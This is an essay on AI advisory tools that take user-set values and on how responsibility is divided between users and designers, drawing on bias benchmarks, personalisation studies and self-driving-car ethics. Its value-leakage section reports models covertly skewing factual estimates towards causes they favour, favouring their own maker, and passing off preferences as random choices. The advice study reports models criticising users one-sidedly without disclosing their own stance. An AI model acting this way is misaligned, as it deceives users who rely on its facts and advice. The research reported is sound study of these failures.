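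Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader to address the concern about a model grading itself. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

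OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from heated liberal to heated conservative. A grading model checked the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. The models were least objective when answering heated liberal questions. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual replies showed any political bias, but that figure is low partly because few conversations have a political slant.

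Both tests measure how neutral an unconfigured model is, mostly on American politics and one reply at a time. Neither company requires a configured model to meet the same standard. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default "with the user in control", and Anthropic lets developers who build on Claude make it reflect their own values. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users saw a left-leaning slant in several popular models, and a slight change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral and more trusted.

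Scores have stayed high since then. TokenFeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially it promises* reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026, and Anthropic still publishes results on political even-handedness with its new models. But a model that argues either side well on request can still give one-sided advice. Other researchers began testing for this in 2026.

### Arguing a side and giving advice

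Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models. Fifty questions concerned public policy, 50 moral dilemmas, 50 social conventions and 50 software choices, and the other 20 asked how far people should trust AI. Each question had two opposing answers. The researchers asked every question in four framings, always in a fresh conversation:

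- **Forced choice:** The model had to pick a side, which the researchers treated as its own position.
- **Advocacy:** The user asked for the strongest argument for one side.
- **Hypothetical:** The user had been asked the question, leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking it through.
- **Advice:** The user had to make the decision, leaned towards one side and wanted the same help.

In the hypothetical framing, for example, someone has asked the user whether it is acceptable to stand up as soon as a plane lands, while in the advice framing the user's own plane has just landed.

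Two other AI models scored each reply from −4 to +4. A positive score means that the reply supports the side the model picked in the forced choice. Let A be the score when the user leans towards that side and B the score when the user leans the other way. The two measures are then

own influence = (A + B) / 2

ask influence = (A − B) / 2

A model that always argues for the user's side scores 4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. A model that always argues for its own side scores 4 and 4, so its own influence is 4 and its ask influence is 0. If a model never takes sides, both influences are 0.

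In one pair of replies, Claude Sonnet 5 advised users on whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. In the forced choice, the model picked "acceptable". It told a user who leaned towards "not acceptable" that this view was probably too absolute, which scored +2.0. It helped a user who leaned towards "acceptable" make that view more precise, which scored +1.5. Own influence for this pair is 1.75 and ask influence is −0.25, so the user's opinion made almost no difference to which side the reply supported.

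In the advocacy framing, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength, with ask influence averaging 3.87 and own influence close to zero. This framing resembles Anthropic's paired requests, so a model can do very well on such a test regardless of how it behaves when someone wants advice. The table gives the results for public policy in the hypothetical framing.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
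|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly reinforced the user's existing view. Grok often gave its own view instead. When asked about cancelling student debt, it began every reply with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Claude and Muse usually gave no verdict, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on 4%. Since every model could argue either side when asked, Pradhan and colleagues conclude that these differences come from training rather than ability.

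The models also pushed their own positions least on policy. Every model pushed its position more than four times as hard on moral questions. Pradhan and colleagues found no public test of contested moral advice comparable to the political ones. In the advice framing, where the user had a real decision to make, ask influence fell by a further half point on average and own influence stayed about the same.

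In the hypothetical framing, the models also criticised the user's view one-sidedly in 46% of replies when it conflicted with their own position, compared with 16% when it matched. Of all the one-sidedly critical replies, 85% did not disclose the model's own view. Claude disclosed its view in 42% of its critical replies, GPT in 9% and Muse in none. Pradhan and colleagues want models to say when their own position is shaping the advice, which designers would be responsible for ensuring.

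The 85% figure overstates how hidden some of this influence was. A reply that starts with "No, governments should not cancel student debt" counts as disclosing nothing unless it presents this as the model's own view, even though the disagreement is obvious. The figure is more worrying for replies in which the model offers to test the user's view and then lists mainly objections. Some of the questions also seem to have better and worse answers. For example, one asks whether an executive should secretly use a competitor's confidential information, and a model that advises everyone against it is not obviously doing anything wrong.

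These results bear on neutral treatment because people with the same question got different amounts of criticism depending on whether they agreed with the model. Pradhan and colleagues also suggest that people who keep consulting one assistant may drift towards its positions. That would be a failure of neutral effect, but the researchers scored replies and did not study their readers.

### A position inside a compliant model

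Ministral agreed with nearly everyone about policy, so its replies showed almost nothing of its own position, but its internal state did carry information about that position. Pradhan and colleagues found this by training a probe on the three models whose weights they could run themselves. The probe was a simple classifier that used the numbers a network computes partway through processing a request to predict whether the user's lean matched the side the model picked when forced to choose. For Ministral on policy questions, it was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%.

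A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output, so the researchers tested whether the model's position influenced its replies by shifting those internal numbers in the opposite direction. Qwen's average score moved from +1.29 to −1.76, so its replies changed sides. Ministral's replies also changed sides, but Muse's barely moved. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect. In the advocacy framing, the shift against the model's position did not affect replies. The position seems to be present whatever the user asks for, but to influence the reply only when the user wants help deciding.

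Pradhan and colleagues list several limits. They did not study the internal states of any closed model. The probe may partly detect the model's general assistant persona. At full strength, the shift garbled about half of Ministral's replies, although a weaker shift had a similar effect and left nearly all of them fluent. AI judges did all the scoring, with no human ratings to check them against. Each framing used a single English template. Nobody knows whether the results hold in longer conversations or for users who state no opinion. The researchers use a model's "position" to mean only the option it picks when forced to choose, not a belief.

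The study also doesn't answer Flora's main question, because its users stated a conclusion they leaned towards, whereas Flora states her values. If she leaned towards the local beef because she wrongly thought it had a small carbon footprint, a model would serve her values by criticising her choice, not by agreeing with it.

### Giving a model a full set of values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested models that had a description of the user's values. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which describes people by how they rank 19 basic values, such as security, tradition, achievement, power and concern for others. A representative sample of 959 Americans filled in a questionnaire based on the theory, and the researchers chose 152 of the resulting profiles that differed as much as possible from one another.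 They then created 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two values conflict.

An AI rater judged how strongly each reply expressed each relevant value. The researchers then compared the order of the values in the reply with their order in the user's profile, using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are n values and no ties, and d is the difference between a value's two ranks, the correlation is

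ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match exactly, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With four values, a reply that swaps the user's top two and keeps the other two in place has a correlation of 1 − 6 × 2/60, or 0.8.

| What the model had to work with | Correlation with the user's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 |
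| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| The whole value profile | 0.29 |
| Values selected for the question | 0.37 |
| Selected values plus extra training for each value | 0.52 |

Demographic facts did not help, which counts against tools that guess a person's values from the group she belongs to. Configuration helped, and it helped more when the model got less information. The researchers scored each value by multiplying its importance to the user by its relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1). They gave the model the two highest-scoring values and also named relevant values that the user cared little about.

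*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in a simpler task, in which a model chooses the better of two written answers for a particular user. Given a full profile, including about 200 statements of the user's values, the best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time. Given only the relevant statements, they did so more than 99% of the time. That figure is high partly because the researchers had discarded any question that a strong model got wrong under those conditions. But the drop below 75% still shows that the models had trouble finding the relevant part of a long profile. When the user's values favoured one answer and her preferred style favoured the other, the models usually followed the style. A longer questionnaire might therefore give Flora worse advice than her three weights, unless the tool can work out which of her answers are relevant to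 lunch.

Some users also benefited less than others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh grouped users by the value that mattered most to them. Even with the best method, the average correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 across the groups, and it was generally lowest for people who most valued power, status or achievement. The researchers suspect that training makes models cautious and considerate by default, which makes other priorities harder to express. Ghate and colleagues found a different default in the models they tested, which favoured secular answers over traditional ones when given no information about the user. Developers use models of this kind to train other models, so the preference could spread.

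This is the most direct evidence about neutral treatment, because it compares how well the same tool serves people with different values. A designer could not easily defend the gap as a kind of moral filter, because wanting to succeed at work doesn't usually violate anyone's basic claims. A filter would also result from a decision that someone could defend or correct, whereas this gap does not.

The figures deserve some caution. The main results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, although a larger one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.06 for no information, 0.21 for the full profile and 0.35 for selected values. The improvement was also hard for people to see. On a six-point scale, human readers rated the presence of the selected values at 4.62 in configured replies and 4.44 in unconfigured ones. They also rated the reasoning in replies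 from the method with the highest correlation lower, at 3.88 out of 5, compared with 4.10 for the unconfigured model.

### Naming a single value

In other results, configuration appears to work almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues told two larger models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, to act as someone governed by a "single supreme principle", and named one of ten values. The named value ranked first in all 20 combinations of model and value. Power, for example, ranked ninth among GPT-5.2's values and last among Qwen3-Max's without the instruction, but first for both when the instruction named it.

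This is compatible with a correlation of 0.37 or less, because coming first is only part of getting the order right. If a reply puts the user's most important value first but reverses the other three, the differences in rank are 0, 2, 0 and 2, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 8/60, or 0.2. The instruction also removed the hardest part of the task, since a supreme principle always takes priority. Zhang and colleagues also used much larger models than Llama 3.1 8B, which probably explains some of the difference.

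Most people don't have a supreme principle, so an adviser can follow a user's most important value perfectly and still recommend the wrong option. If the quinoa has run out and the tool considers only animals, Flora's most important value, it will recommend the roast beef, which has the best remaining score for animals. Her actual weights put the salmon first and the beef last.

Models can also apply a value without endorsing it. When Zhang and colleagues invited ten models to evaluate each value positively, the replies about power and conformity were still slightly critical on average. When they invited criticism, the replies still defended independence and concern for all people. A user who prizes power might therefore get advice that fits her aims but is slightly critical of power.

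The evidence is mixed on whether a model's default values make it harder to steer towards other values. For *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of people with different values facing 345 high-stakes dilemmas, and asked models what each person would find acceptable. The more a model favoured one value by default, the harder it was to steer towards a competing one, but the correlation was weak (−0.24). The correlation was clear in the Qwen and Llama models but not statistically significant in the Mistral, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 models. Larger models were easier to steer overall.

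Lee and colleagues also found that models handle evenly balanced values badly. When a person endorsed both sides equally, the correct answer was that her view was ambiguous, but GPT-5 said so only 24% of the time. When one side mattered somewhat more to her, GPT-5 was right 95% of the time. A diner who is torn between two dishes may get a confident recommendation that her values don't support.

### When values change the facts

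A configurable tool is supposed to supply facts and leave the values to the user. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They define value leakage as a model's own values influencing an answer against the user's wishes, and call it covert if someone who took the model's words at face value would think the answer unbiased. To detect it, they asked models the same question several times, changing only a detail that should not have affected the answer.

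In one test, a user asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet. An estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause, and a lower one would send it to a bad cause. Other versions swapped the causes. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold helped the good cause. In one run where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and answered 36 million. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described the estimate as honest. A Qwen model stated in its reasoning that it was aiming for the good cause.

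Other tests were closer to ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI bubble less likely to burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, its maker, than when the user was considering one in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In another test, users who couldn't decide between two leisure activities asked a model to choose at random. The GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models tended to follow preferences they had stated elsewhere, but mostly presented their choices as random.

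Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. They developed most of the tests on Claude, which probably makes it look worse than other models. A model that shows no bias may simply have no preference between the outcomes. Many of the biases were small, and some of the tests were artificial.

But a small bias can change a recommendation. The thrifty diner's tool gave the chicken 7 for cost and a total of 6.3, just ahead of the quinoa's 5.9. If the tool relied on a model whose bias in favour of animals lowered the chicken's cost score to 6, the chicken's total would fall to 5.5 and the tool would recommend the quinoa. The diner gave animals only a tenth of the weight, and he could not correct the error by changing his settings, because it lies in a figure he takes to be a fact. Such leakage would undermine all three kinds of neutrality. The model's values would enter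 the tool's content, and the tool would serve thrifty diners worse than those who care about animals and move orders away from meat.

Nobody could detect this bias from a single answer, but a designer could look for it by asking for the same cost score with and without a sentence about how the farm treats its chickens. Removing the bias may be harder. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade texts that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher marks to texts labelled with the name of a more capable model. An instruction to grade fairly removed this grading bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's.

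## What is the user who supplies the values responsible for?

The thrifty diner entered his weights correctly and still got the wrong recommendation, because a bias had lowered the chicken's score for cost. It seems unfair to hold him responsible for that. Yet there is a simple argument that users who supply the values are responsible for what follows:

1. The user chose the values.
2. She could have chosen others.
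3. The tool only gave her advice.
4. She made the decision.
5. So she is responsible for the outcome.

The argument works for Flora's original menu with correct data. She chose to give animals half of the weight, and she could have given it to cost instead, or ignored the tool and had the beef. If her friends ask why she ordered the quinoa, she owes them a reason beyond the tool's recommendation.

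But blame requires both control and knowledge, and each premise can be true even if the user lacks one of them. Flora controls the numbers she enters, but she may not know whether the tool counts suffering per animal or per kilogram. If the tool worked out her values from old receipts, she didn't choose them. If she entered the weights herself, she could have chosen different ones, but only for the values on the designer's list. O'Neill and colleagues point out that a user can disregard a recommendation or stop using the tool at any time. This gives Flora control over whether to follow the advice, but she consulted the tool because she didn't know which dish was best, so she lacks the knowledge to use that control well.

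Flora's decision is still her own when the data are wrong. If an outdated record leads her to order a factory-farmed chicken, her friends can ask for her reasons, and she has good ones. She doesn't deserve blame for the state of the farm. The argument's conclusion is therefore too broad. Flora is responsible for the weights she knowingly entered and for relying on the tool, but she is responsible for the outcome only as far as she could reasonably have foreseen it.

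### Leaving the values to the user

The researchers who discussed the heart scan want users to take on more of this responsibility. They say designers should leave ethical choices to users as far as possible, so that a doctor doesn't unknowingly base her decisions on the preferences of a designer who may have no medical training. If she controlled the setting, she could make the program more likely to raise an alarm about a patient with a severe condition, and less likely to raise one about a patient in good general health, for whom needless surgery is the greater danger.

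An earlier commentator suggested training doctors to use such software, telling them how its designers developed it, and agreeing in advance who is responsible for each step. The researchers go further and say that even the program's default state should be the user's responsibility.

Their reason is a good one, because a setting can both show the doctor that there is a choice to make and let her make it. But it does this only if she understands the setting. If the setting were a brightness threshold, it would be unfair to blame her for the medical consequences just because she had chosen the number.

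### The ethical knob

The most detailed proposals for adjustable values concern self-driving cars. The philosopher Jason Millar set out the "tunnel problem" in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A self-driving car is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child falls in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar thinks there is no correct answer that a designer could apply to every such case, so the important question is who should decide.

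Millar compares the choice to end-of-life decisions in a hospital. Doctors let patients decide whether to have chemotherapy or resuscitation, and regard imposing a treatment as paternalism. He argues that a designer who settled the tunnel problem for everyone would be guilty of "paternalism by design". A very old passenger might prefer to die and save the child, and a devoted animal lover might choose to hit the wall even to spare a deer. Designers can't ask about everything, so Millar thinks they should ask only about choices serious enough to need consent, as doctors do.

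In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar (2015) criticises the idea that only people, and never artefacts, can be morally assessed, so his argument is not a defence of neutral technology. A reply to him on the blog of the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics acknowledges that he does not want to allow every setting either.

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a control that would let the passenger make this choice. It has an altruistic mode, which favours other people, an egoistic mode, which favours the passenger, and an impartial mode, which counts everyone equally. A more precise version lets the passenger set a weight, w, for her own life, and gives the other person's life the weight 1 − w. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and chooses the option with the smaller result. In the cases below, swerving endangers only the passenger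 and going straight endangers only a pedestrian.

| Passenger's weight | Risk to passenger if car swerves | Risk to pedestrian if car goes straight | Weighted risks | Car's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 and 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 and 0.28 | Goes straight |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 and 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 and 0.05 | Goes straight |

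The second and third rows differ only in the passenger's setting, so the setting determines who is in danger. Contissa and colleagues conclude that responsibility for the basic ethical choice moves from the manufacturer to the user. However, the law often excuses people who harm someone else to escape a grave danger they didn't create. A passenger who set the knob to protect her own life might be able to use this excuse, but a programmer might not, because he is not in danger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the excuse should cover a case like the last row, where the car kills a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk. If the knob allowed an illegal setting, they would hold both the passenger and the manufacturer liable.

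People who choose in advance also lose an excuse. A human driver who runs into several people, when she could have swerved and killed one, can say she let them die but did not actively kill anyone. Contissa and colleagues think this distinction disappears when someone programs the car beforehand, because going straight is then as deliberate as swerving. The same applies to a user who configures an advisory tool at leisure, since she can't blame her choice of weights on a split-second reaction.

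Two other researchers argued in 2017 that every car should have the same mandatory setting, because personal settings would leave everyone worse off. Suppose that in each unavoidable crash, a car can save either its one passenger or two pedestrians, and that a woman is equally likely to be any of the three. This table gives her chance of dying in such a crash.

| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
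|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 1/3 | 1 |
| Her car protects her | 0 | 2/3 |

A user is safer if her car is set to protect her, whatever other people choose. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone's risk is 2/3 instead of 1/3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that even people who began with an unselfish setting would eventually switch once they realised that selfish drivers were taking advantage of them. The proposed remedy is for the state to require all cars to minimise harm. Surveys from 2015 support the worry, since most participants wanted other people to ride in cars that minimise deaths but wanted their own car to protect them.

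Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting. He argues that each uses some people merely as a means of saving others, and that a mandatory setting also takes a moral decision away from the individual. He would give cars no rule for choosing between lives. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving also opposed offsetting lives against one another. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) discusses the "(non-)regulation" of these dilemmas in Germany's 2021 law.

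The prisoner's dilemma shows a limit to holding each user responsible for her own setting. Every passenger could give a sensible reason for setting her autonomous vehicle to protect her, but together they would cause deaths that a common rule would have prevented. There is a good case for restricting settings that endanger strangers. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* takes a middle position, arguing for mandatory defaults with limited user control.

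A car differs from an advisory tool once the user has chosen a setting. The car applies the setting in a fraction of a second and the passenger can't reconsider, so the setting has nearly the same effect as turning the wheel. Flora's weights don't decide what she eats, since she could put all the weight on cost and still order the quinoa. She therefore bears less responsibility for the outcome when she sets the weights and more when she orders, because she then has a second chance to notice a mistake. An assistant that orders her lunch without asking removes that second chance and is more like the car. Bracanović's proposal also has no equivalent for advice, because a car can brake without ranking anyone's life, but a lunch tool with no values has no basis for recommending a dish.

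### Values set for someone else

The comparison with medicine in Millar's Robohub essay is weakest when a passenger chooses to protect herself, because she risks the child's life, whereas a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own. The rule that medical software should leave ethical choices to its users has a similar problem, since those users are doctors and scientists but the patient has the most at stake.

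Suppose a doctor thinks a missed disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and so sets the program's threshold at 0.1. Her patient, who dreads invasive tests, thinks the two errors are equally bad and would have set it at 0.5. The patient's probability of disease is 0.3. The program flags the patient, she has the test, and the test injures her. She didn't choose the values and could not have chosen others, so the argument for the user's responsibility doesn't apply to her, even if she agreed to the test on the doctor's recommendation.

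The doctor must answer for the tool's setting because she chose it and could have asked what the patient wanted. Her role also gives her a duty to find out before she chooses. If the patient is unconscious, the doctor can only make a reasonable guess, and she deserves blame only if she guesses carelessly. In mass screening, nobody can agree a threshold with each of tens of thousands of people, so those who run the programme must be able to justify one threshold to all of them.

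A clinician can also be responsible for accepting the recommendation. *Diffused responsibility* describes a hypothetical clinician who follows an AI system's advice to operate on a cancer patient instead of giving radiotherapy. The patient's general health makes surgery risky, and the operation does serious harm. The clinician might have disagreed but gone along because the system had always been right before. The system's record is a poor excuse if she knew how frail the patient was, since she had a specific reason to think this case was different, but she has a much better excuse if nobody could have detected the risk.

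The same division applies if Flora orders lunch for her grandmother and leaves her own weights in the tool. Her grandmother lives on a small pension and would have entered the thrifty diner's weights, which favour the chicken. The tool recommends the quinoa, and her grandmother has to pay the higher price. Flora should have asked her grandmother what mattered to her, and she can't reply that the user chose the values, because she was the user.

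### Can the tool take a share?

If users aren't responsible for everything, perhaps the tool is responsible for some of the rest. In 2022, philosophers at the University of Bucharest devised a test of whether an artificial moral advisor could be. They started from Aristotle's account of when people deserve praise or blame. For Aristotle, a person acts involuntarily if an outside force moves him, as wind moves a ship, or if he gives someone a drink without knowing that it contains poison. Threats can also excuse, as when a tyrant will kill a man's family unless he does something shameful. Full responsibility requires deliberation as well. The resulting test has four conditions:

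- Causation: the agent brings about the outcome by an action, or a failure to act, that it initiates and controls.
- Freedom: it acts on its own will and intention, without coercion.
- Knowledge: it knows the relevant details of the situation.
- Deliberation: it can judge the moral significance of what it does.

The philosophers apply the test to a case adapted from Robert Sparrow. Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If the doctors do nothing, he will die and his organs will save three people. If they intervene, he may live for another ten years with a low quality of life. Adam asks an artificial moral advisor what to do and follows its recommendation.

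In the philosophers' view, the advisor meets none of the four conditions. Adam set the purpose and started the chain of events. The advisor's data and Adam's stated preferences constrain its answer, and it can't choose its own goals. It has only the information it was given about the family, and it lacks the experience from which people develop practical wisdom.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Adam would also have started the chain of events if he had asked a friend, yet a friend who gave reckless advice could deserve blame. The philosophers reply that a friend is an agent with purposes of her own, so the advisor's lack of such purposes matters more than Adam's final say. Their point about knowledge has also weakened, because current AI models can ask questions and search for information. But better information would not give a tool purposes it had set for itself, so the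 tool would still fail their test, which requires all four conditions.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that people may be entitled to defer to one another's moral advice partly because they can hold an adviser to account, which they may be unable to do with a tool. Flora would then need better evidence that the tool is reliable than she would need for a friend. Bertina and Shakeri (2026) argue in *Irresponsible Counselors* that chatbots make this lack of accountability easy to forget. Users can feel in control and feel that they have found a neutral, understanding counsellor, although nobody clearly answers for the advice.

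Even if the tool bears no responsibility, the user may not bear all of it. The Bucharest philosophers conclude that humans always bear the responsibility, but they also call users "fully" responsible for what they do on an advisor's suggestion. The claim about users needs further argument because designers are human too, and the philosophers leave the question of how to divide responsibility among humans for other work. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that treating AI as a moral agent helps its makers avoid responsibility. Blaming the user for everything would help the makers avoid responsibility just as much.

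The philosophers also claim that an advisor can increase its user's responsibility. They deny that responsibility is a fixed amount that people must divide between them. An advisor that explains the likely consequences of each option gives its user more knowledge and helps her deliberate, so she meets two of the four conditions more fully. This makes her more blameworthy for a bad choice, and more praiseworthy for a good one, than someone who chose without help.

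The part about blame is convincing when the advisor has informed Flora. If the tool warns her that its record of the chicken's farm is two years old, and she orders the chicken without asking the waiter, she can't plead ignorance as easily as someone who saw no warning. A bare instruction to order the chicken would not have weakened her excuse in this way. The claim therefore fits Landes and colleagues' inspiration machines, which help people think, better than it fits authority machines. The part about praise is more doubtful. People often give less credit for a success that came easily, and a good choice may deserve less praise if the advisor did most of the thinking.

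### When does the user have an excuse?

Suppose that the quinoa has run out and that Flora, in a hurry, enters her weights the wrong way round, putting 0.2 on animals and 0.5 on cost. With the correct weights, the salmon would have won 3.9 to 3.7. Instead the chicken wins 5.5 to 3.3, and she orders it. She didn't know that the recommendation rested on the wrong values, but that was her own fault, because a glance at the screen would have shown her the mistake. She deserves only a little blame, because little was at stake. A doctor who made the same slip with a cancer threshold would deserve much more, because the doctor had a much stronger reason to check.

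In another version, Flora never opens the settings. The tool's default copies the choices of other diners, who mostly want a cheap lunch, so it recommends the chicken even though the quinoa is available. If the tool announced "No values entered: ranking mainly by price" and offered a simple way to change this, leaving the default in place was her choice. If the default was on a page that few people find, she has a good excuse, because she didn't know about the choice or have a fair chance to make it. The rule that users should be responsible for defaults is reasonable only for defaults they know about. Contissa and colleagues suggest that buying a car with a fixed ethical setting could be much the same choice as turning the knob, but that also assumes the buyer knows which setting the car has.

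Flora might instead describe her concerns to an AI model, which recommends the salmon and gives a fluent explanation based on a wrong emissions figure that she can't check. Bertina and Shakeri cite research that treats such advice as a "credence good", whose quality the user can't observe directly and so judges by signs such as professional design and a confident tone. Her inability to check the advice excuses Flora's belief about the emissions, since she had no better source at the table and little depended on it. It would not excuse her if she were ordering for a friend with a nut allergy and relied on the model's assurance that the salmon was safe, because she could have asked the waiter. A user isn't to blame for missing an error hidden inside the tool, but she is still responsible for deciding whether the stakes are too high to rely on a tool she can't check.

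Finally, suppose the screen asks Flora to number her concerns. She types 1 for animals, 2 for the climate and 3 for cost, meaning first, second and third. The tool treats the numbers as weights, so cost counts three times as much as animals. With the quinoa gone, the chicken scores about 5.7 and the salmon 3.3. This is the same bad recommendation she got by entering her weights the wrong way round, but she isn't to blame for the misreading. She stated her values in a way that most people would understand, and the designer was responsible for making the tool apply them correctly.

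The user might still have been suspicious, because she knew that the chicken probably came from a factory farm and she had told the tool that animals mattered most. If she had no time to think about it, she has a good excuse. She loses that excuse if the tool displayed "Cost: 50%" beside its recommendation and she saw it but ordered the chicken anyway.

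## What does the designer remain responsible for?

The designer was responsible for his tool's mistake of treating Flora's 1, 2 and 3 as weights, because he had decided how it would interpret what people typed. He was responsible even though he had never met her and did not choose her lunch. Other recommendations also depend on designers' decisions, even when the user has entered every weight herself.

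Blame requires control and knowledge, and designers usually have a good deal of both. The designer chose the weighted sum, the measure of animal welfare and the list of values, and those choices affect the ranking whatever weights a diner enters. The designer also decided which of these choices diners could change. A designer can anticipate roughly how people will use the tool, and is often the only person who can inspect it. The designer can enter weights for ten thousand imaginary diners and find out which of them get bad advice, while Flora sees only one recommendation at a time.

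The business ethicist Kirsten Martin argues in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2017) that firms are responsible for the values in their algorithms and for how those algorithms divide a decision between software and people. She concludes that if the design prevents users from taking responsibility within the decision, the designer is accountable for the ethical consequences.

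To take responsibility for a mistake, a user has to be able to notice it, judge how serious it is and correct it. Suppose one version of the lunch tool displays only "Order the chicken", while a second also shows each dish's scores and the date of the farm's last inspection. If the inspection record is outdated, a diner using the second version could notice. By Martin's principle, the designer of the first version therefore bears more responsibility, even though both versions use the same record.

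The case of Catherine Taylor, an American job applicant, shows how much the chance to question software's answer can matter. The Red Cross turned her down after software attached another person's damaging record to her name. The same false match counted against her when she applied for federal housing, until an official questioned it.

A firm that chooses a model too complicated for anyone to question in this way still has to justify that choice. It may be a good choice if the model gives much better advice than a sum that Flora could check by hand. The firm has also taken on the checking that its users can no longer do.

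### Can designers foresee how people will use a tool?

The maker of a lunch tool knows what it is for, but the maker of a general AI model can object that millions of people will use the model in ways nobody could list in advance, and that people should not be held responsible for what they could not foresee.

The principle behind this objection is sound. *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2012) discusses "The Rules", five principles that more than 50 people from nine countries had signed by then. Under the first rule, the people who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects.

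But a maker can foresee a kind of use without foreseeing each instance. An AI company can know that people will ask what to eat, and that some of them will have allergies, without having imagined Flora's restaurant. Companies can also learn from real use. OpenAI could estimate how often ChatGPT's replies showed political bias because it had real replies to study, and it could study advice about food in a similar way. A company that advertises an assistant for any question can hardly claim that questions about food were outside its purpose.

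The objection is stronger when users ignore a tool's stated purpose. Suppose a hospital kitchen used the lunch tool to plan meals for kidney patients, although the designer had said clearly that it did not account for medical diets. Grodzinsky and colleagues think that people who plan to use a tool in a way its makers didn't intend should ask them first. If the kitchen didn't ask and a patient fell ill, the kitchen would be mainly responsible. But if the firm's records later showed that dozens of hospitals were doing the same, the use would become foreseeable, and the firm would have to warn the hospitals or block the use.

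A firm can't completely test even the foreseeable uses of its tool, but it can reasonably concentrate on advice that many people ask for or that could do serious harm. Answers about whether a dish contains nuts deserve more testing than answers about the carbon footprint of salmon, even if fewer people ask about nuts.

### What do designers owe their users?

The designer decides what users can set, so she should let them choose a setting when reasonable people disagree about it and users can understand the choice. The weight given to animals meets both conditions, but users can't understand the choice of a brightness threshold in a heart scan.

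Where the tool offers no setting, the designer should tell users what she chose for them. Flora cannot allow for a measure of welfare she has never heard of. A sentence such as "We count suffering per kilogram of meat" would let her judge whether the measure fits her concern, provided it appears beside the recommendation and not on page 40 of the terms of use. The fifth of the Rules also forbids designers to deceive users, explicitly or implicitly, about an artefact or its foreseeable effects. Advertising a tool as neutral while keeping its measure secret comes close to implicit deception.

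The duty to disclose also covers unintended influences. Much of the one-sided criticism in Pradhan and colleagues' study reflected undisclosed positions. The models' makers may not have intended these, but they can test for them.

A designer can't disclose every value judgment in a tool, and nobody would read a full list. She can prioritize the choices that most often change the recommendation. Disclosing a bad choice also doesn't make it acceptable. A tool labeled "We do not check for allergens" would still be a poor one to offer diners.

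Many users never change the settings, so the designer chooses for them when she sets the default. She should be able to justify her choice to those users, partly by considering whether they could tell if it was wrong for them. A thrifty diner can still see the prices on the menu if the lunch tool ignores cost, but Flora can't tell from the menu that the tool ignores animals. That is a reason to count animals by default, although the cattle farmer could complain that this builds Flora's outlook into the tool. The designer could avoid the dispute by having the tool show the best dish for each value until the diner sets some weights.

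The designer must also check that the settings do what their labels promise. Some of these checks require no view about which values matter. Suppose the quinoa is ahead of the chicken and has the better score for animals. A diner now raises the weight on animals, w, and lowers the other weights in proportion. Each dish's total is

total = w × animals + (1 − w) × rest

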